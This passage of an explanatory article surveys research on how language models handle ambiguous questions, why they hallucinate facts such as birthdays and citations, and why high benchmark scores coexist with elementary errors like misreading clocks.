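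Su and Cardie separately measured whether models recognize ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. In one test, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they had to answer it, and a separate model checked whether the response contained a clarifying question.

Most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but when they had to answer, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, on up to about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, and most then almost never asked about clear questions.

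The paper's title overstates what the models recognise. Most models did worse on the clear questions than on the ambiguous ones, often calling the clear ones ambiguous too. A model that called every question ambiguous would get a perfect score on the ambiguous ones, just as a model that always recommended driving would get the car-wash question right. GPT-4 tended to call questions clear instead, and recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. In the other test, the request for an answer may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification. The ten models were older ones, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so current assistants may ask more often.

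Su and Cardie blame training that rewards responses people rate as helpful, which can favour a direct answer over a clarifying question, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation. In the task-based conversations that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined, people also usually guessed what an ambiguous phrase referred to and rarely asked, even though acting on a guess could waste effort. Language models given the same conversations sometimes asked.

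### Listing the readings

In November 2025, Saparina and Lapata proposed putting up to five readings in a single response, each with its own answer. For the film request, the user would see one query labelled "budget applies to both genres" and another labelled "budget applies only to thrillers".

They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. Let $A$ be the set of valid answers, $P$ the set that the model lists, and $m$ the number of matches between them. When each answer is either right or wrong, the reward is

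$$R=\begin{cases} m/|A| & \text{if the request is ambiguous}\\ m/|P| & \text{if it has one reading}\end{cases}$$

If an ambiguous request has three valid answers and the model lists two of them, it receives a reward of two thirds. If a clear request has one valid answer and the model lists it with two invalid ones, the reward is one third. The reward therefore encourages the model to list every valid answer to an ambiguous request without adding extra answers to a clear one. The training data need to include only the valid answers, not explanations of the readings.

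These are the results on Ambrosia, a test in which models turn requests into database queries:

| Model | Training for this task | Ambiguous: every reading covered | Clear: listed answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | imitating examples | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | two-part reward | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 14.5% | 51.8% |
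| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | none | 16.0% | 53.8% |

All five were told to look for different readings. The small model led GPT-5.4 partly because it had trained on other requests from the same collection. On AmbiQT, a different set of database requests, the small model covered every reading 49.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without the special training. The version that had learned by imitation fell to 9.1%, so training with the reward had taught the small model something more general than the format of Ambrosia's examples.

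Listing worked less well on clear questions about a passage of text. The trained model usually included the right answer, but only 40.7% of the answers it listed were correct, almost the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata had repeated the ambiguous training examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without the repetition, 82.1% of the listed answers to clear questions were correct, but the model covered every reading of an ambiguous question only 15.5% of the time, down from 61.0%. Developers therefore have to decide how many needless alternatives to accept to avoid missing a reading. The researchers prefer the extra alternatives, especially where giving a wrong answer without mentioning other readings could be dangerous.

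### Readings that a model can't answer

A model can't list an answer it never learned. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues proposed separating the ambiguity of a question from the ambiguity that a particular model can handle. Let $W(x)$ be the set of all correct answers to question $x$ under its various readings, and let $M(x)$ be the subset that the model can produce. For the Jungle Book question, $W(x)$ contains both actors, but $M(x)$ contains only Johansson if the model learned about the 2016 film and not the older one.

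Their method, CircleClar, estimates $M(x)$ using only the model's outputs:

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers, and merge those that mean the same.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer fits. "Sterling Holloway" might lead to "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?"
3. Put the rewritten question to the model several times.
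4. Keep the answer if it is the most frequent response and appears in at least a set share of the attempts.

An invented answer often fails the last step, because the model doesn't reliably give the same answer to the rewritten question. But a mistake the model makes consistently will pass.

To check the estimates, the researchers gave each model the correct rewritten questions from the dataset and recorded which ones it answered reliably. They scored each method from 0 to 100, penalising missing and extra answers. On 1,000 AmbigQA questions, Qwen3-30B scored 46.3 with CircleClar and 24.5 when asked once to list everything. GPT-5.5 scored 49.3 and 46.9. The stronger model gained little from the additional steps, at least on this dataset, whose lists of valid answers are often incomplete. Across all the models and datasets, CircleClar scored best in seven of twelve comparisons.

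Tang and colleagues also use the size of the estimated set to choose a response. The model declines to answer if the set is empty, gives the answer if there is only one, and asks what the user meant if there are more. In most of their comparisons, this method chose the correct response more often than the model did when asked to decide directly.

But the correct choice depends on what the model can answer, which may not be what the user needs. Under this rule, a model that can name only the actor from the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson", even if the user is asking about the 1967 film. If the model can tell there are two films, it would do better to say which film its answer is about. The researchers acknowledge that their set leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer.

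### What guessing, listing and asking cost

Guessing takes the least effort until the guess is wrong. Suppose the most probable reading has probability $p$, a wrong guess costs the user $C$ minutes, and replying to a clarifying question takes $q$ minutes. If the reply settles the matter, asking is better than guessing when

$$(1-p)\,C>q$$

Suppose a wrong guess wastes five minutes and a reply takes half a minute. At $p=60\%$, guessing wastes two minutes on average, so asking is better. At $p=95\%$, guessing wastes only a quarter of a minute on average, so asking would be a needless interruption. Rarely asking may therefore be sensible if most of the questions an assistant receives have one dominant reading, but it wastes time when the readings are similarly likely.

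Listing two short answers might take only a few more seconds of the user's time, which is better than either alternative when the readings are about equally likely. This advantage disappears if each answer is a long report or if there are many readings. About 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five readings, and one has 41.

Saparina and Lapata compared listing the possible readings with asking a clarifying question, using a large model to play the user and give every plausible reply. Their trained model covered every reading for 63.4% of the ambiguous database requests when it asked and 74.1% when it listed. Some clarifying questions were about the wrong detail, and the simulated user sometimes left out a plausible reply. The result is weak evidence about which approach works better for people, since a real user needs only one reading and can correct a misunderstanding. The model also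 had no training in asking. Saparina and Lapata suggest that the assistant show the readings as options and let the user type something else if none fits.

When an ambiguous request calls for an action, an agent often can't follow every reading. It can't both delete a folder and keep it, for example. But it can still list the options before acting. If deleting the wrong folder would lose five hours of work, a half-minute question is worth asking even when the agent is 99% sure, because guessing would lose three minutes on average.

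## Facts that follow no pattern

A question can be clear and still have an answer that the model never learned, as with the Swahili word "kichwa". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

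All three dates were in the requested format, and models like this one rarely misspell a word. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model gets many chances to learn them. A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts, including any number of other people's birthdays.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) state this contrast as a theorem. The theorem concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained further to give useful answers. Finished assistants make the same kind of error. In November 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

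### Writing a statement and judging one

The theorem links generating statements to judging whether a statement is valid. Judging is a yes-or-no classification task, and researchers have studied for decades when classifiers make errors.

Take all the plausible statements of some kind, leaving out gibberish, and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. A base model gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of being the one it generates. Its error rate is the total probability of the errors:

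$$\text{err}=\hat p(E)=\sum_{x\in E}\hat p(x)$$

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. Real training text contains many falsehoods, which should make the model err more often.

For the "is it valid?" task, toss a coin. On heads, draw a statement from $p$, which will be valid. On tails, pick one of the errors, with every error equally likely. The classifier sees only the statement and has to say which kind it is. Nobody needs to build a separate classifier, because the language model can serve as one. It accepts a statement if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that it misjudges in this way, then

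$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration. If $T$ is the set of statements that the model accepts, then

$$\delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|$$

This is the difference between the share of its own output that the model would accept and the share of real text it would accept.

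Suppose the training distribution mentions ten people equally often, always with the correct birthday. There are 3,650 possible statements, of which 10 are valid and 3,640 are errors. A model has learned eight of the birthdays. It mentions all ten people equally often and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the two it doesn't know. It then rejects every statement about those two, including the two valid ones. Since valid statements make up half of the classification task, it misjudges 10% of the cases. The table compares this model with two others:

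| Model | Misjudged | $\delta$ | Lowest error rate allowed | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows eight people, guesses for two | 10% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Mentions only the eight it knows | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Gives every statement equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The second model avoids errors by never mentioning two of the people, so its output no longer matches the training text, and $\delta$ rises to 20%. The third model is almost always wrong even though its $\delta$ is zero.

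### Why the bound holds

The proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. Each error that the model accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ of appearing in its output. The same error appears in the classification task with probability $1/(2|E|)$, because half of the statements in that task are valid. The model therefore generates accepted errors at least twice as often as it misjudges them in the classification task.

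The rejected statements that are misjudged are the valid ones. Doubling their share of the classification task gives the share of real text that the model rejects. If $\delta$ is zero, rejected statements make up the same share of the model's own output. Very little of this rejected output can be valid, because there are only $|V|$ valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem, in which $|V|/|E|$ allows for the valid statements in the rejected output and $\delta$ allows for a difference between the two shares.

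The proof doesn't depend on neural networks or on writing one word at a time, but its result is weak unless $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy makes it small. Suppose 80% of real text lies in $T$, but the model gives $T$ a total probability of only 70%. Scaling up all the probabilities in $T$ by the same factor, and scaling the rest down, would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this simple correction should have made it by the end of training. $\delta$ is exactly the slope of the loss as this factor changes, so it is zero wherever such rescaling can't reduce the loss.

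Some evidence for this comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI found to be well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. However, that test used multiple-choice questions, so it is only indirect evidence that $\delta$ is small in free text.

The theorem also covers answers to questions. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ then becomes the largest number of valid answers for any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. This version makes the unrealistic assumption that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the distributions differ.

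### Estimating what the training data left out

The number of errors a model makes about birthdays depends on how often it is asked about people whose birthdays never appeared in its training data. Nobody can count the missing people by looking through the data, but Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next observation will be something new, called the missing mass, is roughly the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once.

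Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people mentioned only once. A mention picked at random then has a 20% chance of concerning someone who doesn't appear in the other 999. The next mention from the same source would be much like the one picked, so it also has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. The model can only guess that person's birthday, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. A calibrated base model should therefore err on about 20% of birthday questions, even if it remembers every birthday it has seen.

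Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found only once. The rate is a share of mentions rather than people, so if the other 800 mentions concerned 100 celebrities, it would still be 20%, even though two thirds of the people would be mentioned only once. The estimate also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. A model whose users asked mainly about celebrities would make fewer errors.

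The number of people mentioned once, 200, indicates how many others the data missed. The model won't necessarily get those 200 wrong, since it may have memorized their birthdays. The article's summary is unclear on this point because it gives "one-off details" as an example of facts that lead to unavoidable errors. In the proof, the unavoidable errors concern questions whose answers never appeared in the training data.

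More data doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. In many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton. Country capitals, by contrast, appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

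The formal result makes further assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, and there is only one way to write it. With a singleton rate $\text{sr}$ and $N$ training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The third term allows for an unlucky sample. With 1,000 examples it is about 2.4, so the formal bound is far below zero and gives no useful minimum for the error rate. The 20% in the example comes from Turing's estimate. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 0.015, and if the singleton rate is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 18%.

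The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives this from the classification theorem. The training data contain no information about the answers to questions they don't cover, so those answers could be drawn at random after training without changing the outcome. Whichever answers the model accepts or rejects, it should misjudge half of the cases that involve these questions. Doubling this error gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

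The supplement also describes a simple program that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data and, for any other question, picks at random from the possible answers, each equally likely. In the birthday example, its error rate would be about 19.9%. The bound is therefore close to the best a calibrated model can do, but a real network that forgets some of what it has seen will do worse.

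Including "I don't know" in the training data doesn't remove these errors. Suppose people in the training text answer "I don't know" to 30% of birthday questions, whoever the question is about. A base model will learn to give that answer 30% of the time. For a person it has never seen, it will spread the other 70% over 365 dates, giving each a probability of about 0.2%. These probabilities are well calibrated, but a reader sees only the date that the software draws.

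The theorem concerns answers drawn at random in this way. In this example, software that always picked the most probable complete answer would choose "I don't know", because 30% is much more than 0.2%. But it would then decline more often than the training text does, so its output would no longer be calibrated. Further training can also teach a model to decline when it lacks an answer, although Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that reward guessing discourage this.

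### The earlier theorem and its assumptions

The singleton bound began as a simpler result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Its example is a post reporting that "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Nobody can work out from other posts whether this is true. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the statements it generates about people's lunches.

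Kalai and Vempala called such facts arbitrary, as opposed to systematic facts such as 17 < 252,395, which follow from a rule. They found no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. They also said their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because further training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated.

They proved the bound for a model that generates statements without being asked a question. They assumed that each training document contained at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods, and that false statements far outnumbered true ones. The simplest version also assumed that all statements missing from the training data were equally likely to be true. The Nature article adds questions and the option of declining to answer. It also adds the link to classification, so the same theorem covers errors with other causes.

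Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that a model can't escape the earlier bound just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model generates a statement that isn't in its training data. Under the assumption about unseen statements, a model without innovation never hallucinates, and one with innovation almost certainly does at some rate, calibrated or not. More training data can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. But a "fact" here means only a statement that the source of the training data could have produced, and the result holds only if every new statement is equally likely to be true, so it doesn't cover a newly written sum or a correctly spelled new sentence.

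Many facts lie somewhere between a birthday and a sum, because other facts make them more or less plausible without settling them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, changed the assumption to allow for such cases. If the new statements that a model proposes have an average probability $\gamma$ of being true, the expected number of discoveries for each false proposal is

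$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=50\%$ the model makes one discovery for every falsehood, and at 10% it makes one for every nine.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA with given effects. They varied the singleton rate (the share of training examples that appeared only once) and counted how many proposals exactly matched results from after the training data ended. In two families of models, a higher singleton rate consistently led to more matches. A high singleton rate therefore makes a model more likely to produce new claims. How many of those claims are false depends on how much of a pattern there is to learn, and birthdays follow almost none.

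### Learnable rules that a model represents badly

A model can also fail at the classification task when the rule is simple and the training data contain plenty of examples. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from only the two before it. In one of their examples, "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and the same opening with "He" should be followed by "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so a trigram model has to give them the same continuation probabilities. If it outputs "her" with probability $q$ and "his" otherwise, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ after the first opening and $q$ after the second. When both openings are equally common, its average error rate is one half, whatever $q$ is and however much text it was trained on.

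The general result for multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and one correct answer is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve. For the trigram model, $C=2$ and $\text{opt}=\tfrac12$, which gives an error rate of at least one half. There is no $\delta$ in this bound, so giving up calibration wouldn't help. A model that can take account of a longer stretch of text would.

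Counting letters is a more recent example. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model output 2 or 3 each time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Language models receive text as tokens, here perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, counted reliably by spelling out the word and checking each letter.

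Kalai and colleagues infer that the main problem with DeepSeek-V3 was the model rather than the data, assuming that it and R1 had similar training data. They add that unfamiliar questions might also have contributed. But R1's success shows that a similar model could find the answer. Neither model could have used reasoning to work out the birthday of a person who never appeared in its training data.

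Some tasks are too hard for any practical model. For example, nobody can read a well-encrypted message without the key in a reasonable time, so a model that answers instead of declining will almost always be wrong. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text. The classification theorem covers the encrypted message, but the singleton rate doesn't measure either problem.

### A test with films and biographies

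In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between one-off facts and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year.

Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 examples and then had it generate 10,000 of its own. They varied how often facts appeared in the training data, so that the share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose with that share, roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

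This is only half the increase that the singleton rate alone would suggest. The difference is consistent with the theorem if $\delta$, or the similar measure in the earlier version, grows with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose, but they used the theorem as a guide and didn't strictly check the inequality.

The bigram results also mix the two causes of error. A bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can give one comedy the year of another even if it has seen both films many times. A set of 10,000 examples with fewer one-off facts also usually contains fewer different facts, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of one-off facts mattered rather than the overall variety.

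Miao and Kearns then further trained four small, older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2. They wrote 10,000 artificial biographies with seven details each, such as a birth date, a hometown and an employer, and varied the share that appeared only once in the training set from 15.5% to 99.8%. When fewer biographies appeared only once, the models again hallucinated less, and they also recalled details more accurately.

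They also tested whether deliberate miscalibration would reduce hallucination, as the theory allows. They trained the smaller T5 on a set in which about 28% of the biographies appeared once. Late in training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, and recall accuracy stayed roughly at its level before the change. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly, but hallucinations would have remained more common.

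The 40% figure doesn't hold for other models. In both versions of GPT-2, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Repeating them at both stages didn't help any of the models.

The improvement probably occurs because a model trained on a few heavily repeated facts states those facts more often, much like the model that mentioned only the eight people it had learned about. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models generated freely, so the models could keep to facts they had learned well. The improvement might be much smaller when someone asks about a particular person.

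The results fit the theory, but they come from small models and tidy, mostly artificial facts. They don't show what share of birthdays appears only once in the training data of a commercial model, or how often its base version gets them wrong. The test was also not entirely independent of the theory's creators, Kalai and Vempala. The paper thanks them for discussions, and they were apparently its reviewers, listed by the journal as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology".

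### Why invented citations don't fit neatly

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases. If the singleton rate is the main cause of error, language models should do well on scholarly references, because few titles should appear only once in a large training set. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on personal web pages, in CVs, in several indexes and in other papers' references.

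Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They point out that invented citations don't contradict the theorem, because it sets only a minimum error rate. A singleton rate near zero is compatible with any error rate, so it doesn't explain the invented citations.

They suggest the cause may be a poor model, as with counting letters. A database built from the same training data would store each title exactly, but a neural network stores titles less reliably. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity as a possible cause. Even if a network has many more parameters than there are articles, those parameters also have to encode everything else it has learned. This would explain why looking up references in a database can help even when the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

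In 2025, the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, without web search. Each model gave a different wrong title, and they dated the work to 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001. The wrong answers don't show whether the title was too rare in the training data or the models saw it several times without retaining it.

Some requests for references may also have no correct answer other than declining. Kalai and Vempala give the example of asking a model to complete "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...". No list of names would be true, and text that begins this way rarely goes on to say that the writer doesn't know. A lawyer's request for a case supporting an argument that no court has accepted poses much the same problem. Even a model that has learned every real case may produce an invented one, because the request makes a citation the most probable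 kind of answer.

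## Why high test scores and elementary mistakes occur together

A language model can invent a court case and still do well on a law exam. An exam score is an average over many questions, so a model can score high while getting almost all of a small group of them wrong.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that 95% of the cases in a test are typical and 5% are unusual, and that a model is right on 99% of the typical cases and 10% of the unusual ones. Its score is the accuracy $a_k$ on each kind of case, weighted by that kind's share $w_k$ of the test:

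$$A=\sum_k w_k a_k=0.95\times 0.99+0.05\times 0.10=0.9455$$

A model can score 94.6% on a test and still get most of the unusual questions wrong. If it makes 95 mistakes on 9,500 typical questions and 450 on 500 unusual ones, the unusual questions are 5% of the test but account for 83% of the mistakes. Another model that was right on 94.55% of both kinds would get the same score. A user who asked only unusual questions would find the first model wrong nine times out of ten.

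The unusual cases are so rare that they barely affect the score, as with the few cows that didn't stand on grass. Raising accuracy on them from 10% to 29% would add less than one percentage point to the overall score. If half of the cases were unusual, the same model would score 54.5%.

Partial credit can also hide failures. In a November table of 30 programming tasks in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting has a completion rate of 80.9%, which measures how close each attempt came to a full solution. It fully solved only 40.0% of the tasks. The second figure is imprecise because there are only 30 tasks, but even the top of its listed range (24% to 56%) is far below 80.9%.

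### Test questions that resemble the training data

Test questions often come from the same kinds of source as the training data, so a model can do well partly because the questions look familiar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes an experiment that separates familiarity from skill. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models planning problems of eight kinds, such as stacking blocks in a set order, with 45 tasks of each kind. They then scrambled the descriptions to disguise their structure, which left the underlying problems unchanged. For comparison they used LAMA, a conventional program that searches systematically for a plan and is indifferent to the names of things. Adding up the eight kinds gives these totals out of 360:

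| Planner | Standard description | Scrambled description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 matched the search program on the standard descriptions but succeeded a quarter less often when the wording was scrambled. R1's successes fell by 41% and Gemini's by only 6%, so models differ in how much they depend on familiar wording. Some of the decline may occur because a scrambled description is probably harder to follow, even for a reader who has never seen the original.

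In the extreme case, the test questions themselves end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. In 2025, critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, which the company disputed. But contamination can't explain all high scores. MathArena, which uses new mathematics competitions soon after they take place, recorded an accuracy of 97% in December 2025. The models can hardly have memorised those answers, though they had seen many similar problems.

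### Tasks that are easy for people

People tend to judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes them, which is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace this observation to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while basic perception took a lot.

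Reading an analog clock is now the standard example of an elementary task that high-scoring models often get wrong. Alek Safar's ClockBench, launched in September 2025, tests it with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. Stanford HAI contrasts the ClockBench results with the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold medal by solving five of the six problems. In March 2026, the best model on ClockBench, GPT-5.4 High, read 50.6% of the clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people.

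This comparison involves two different models, and one of them was built for hard reasoning. Stanford HAI's charts also allow a fairer one, because several models appear both on ClockBench and on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables:

| Early 2026 | MMMU | ClockBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 15.0% |
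| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 8.9% |
| People | 88.6% (best expert) | about 90% |

Any difference in settings between the two tests could hardly explain gaps of 56 to 75 points. The models could process images, since MMMU also requires that.

In the launch results, people who misread a clock were off by a median of three minutes, while the median error was one hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* compares the weakest model's error to random guessing. The comparison is correct, because a random guess on a 12-hour dial is off by zero to six hours, with a median of three.

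Confusing the hands of a clock can put a reading off by hours. At 2:35 the long hand points exactly at the 7 and the short hand lies a little past the midpoint between 2 and 3. A reader who locates both hands perfectly but swaps them gets about 7:13, an error of more than four and a half hours. In a 2025 study summarised by Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues found that models which confused the hands also became worse at judging their direction. After further training on 5,000 artificial clock pictures, models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

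Both sides of the comparison have changed since. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best ClockBench score in September 2026 was 66.7%, by GPT-5.6 Sol Max, against 90.7% for people. Stanford HAI's figure for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems can occupy mathematicians for hours or days, was 31.3% at the end of 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version. So by the autumn of 2026 the best model solved nearly all of these problems, while the best model at reading clocks still got a third of them wrong.

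Drawing clocks is also hard for models. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical clocks. When the request gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Advertisers usually set watches to 10:10 because it makes them more attractive to buyers (Popular Science, *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*), so that time dominates the photographs that generators learn from. Cazzaniga then asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three right in 34% of the pictures when the request gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the positions of the hands. Adding a drawing of the correct dial raised this to 75%. As with the five-legged dogs, a strong expectation competed with the instructions, and showing the models the correct dial helped more than describing it at greater length.

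A simple task can be hard for one model and easy for another. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four chatbots could report which way each symbol on an eye chart points. In their fast modes, GPT was right on 97.0% of the symbols, Claude on 76.3%, Grok on 64.1% and Gemini on 43.0%. GPT's score suggests that this kind of model can read directions, so the gaps more likely come from differences in training data or in how the models process pictures.

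### One success and dependable success

People usually assume that someone who has solved a hard problem once can do it again. With a model, one success shows only that success is possible. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task and three attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once 99.2% of the time but all three times only 51.2% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.8)^3=0.992\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8^3=0.512$$

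A developer who reports the best of several attempts may have a very different impression of a model than a user who needs every attempt to work.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) measures this difference on 161 questions about scientific images, with three attempts at each. In November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved around three quarters of the questions at least once. Astra solved 63% of the questions all three times, while Kimi solved 45%. So Kimi solved roughly 30% of the questions on some attempts but not others, compared with roughly 12% for Astra.

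Mistakes in this test were far from random. If every question had been equally hard for a model and its attempts independent, a model that solved three quarters of the questions at least once in three attempts would be expected to succeed on 37% of its attempts, and to solve only 5% of the questions all three times. The actual figures are much higher because each model nearly always solved some questions and nearly always failed others.

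Models can make elementary mistakes even on advanced subjects. One test question involves reading the weight range of the spot labelled 22 on a gel that has separated proteins by weight. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 used 20 views of the image, many with grids and reference lines, and answered 50 to 70. Artificial Analysis concludes that it probably relied on the printed label and its arrow rather than the faint spot. Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly.

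METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, reports a model's reliability in terms of task length. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it crosses 80%.

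In December 2025 METR announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, below the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. In the announcement, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR attributes the gap to a flatter curve, because Opus did comparatively well on the longer tasks.

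The two horizons are enough to reconstruct the curve. METR fits it to the logarithm of the time, so for a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the chance of success is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/289)^{0.585}}$$

Here 289 is the 50% horizon in minutes, and the exponent makes $P(27)$ equal to 80%. On this curve the model completes about 43% of tasks that take a person eight hours but fails about one in 28 that take a person one minute. Doubling the exponent while keeping the same 50% horizon would raise the 80% horizon to 88 minutes and reduce failures on one-minute tasks to about one in 760. A flat curve therefore implies both success on some long tasks and elementary mistakes.

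The short end of the curve is an extrapolation, though. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The long end was uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), with 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 that take eight hours or more instead of 14. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from the old set, and newer models have much longer horizons.

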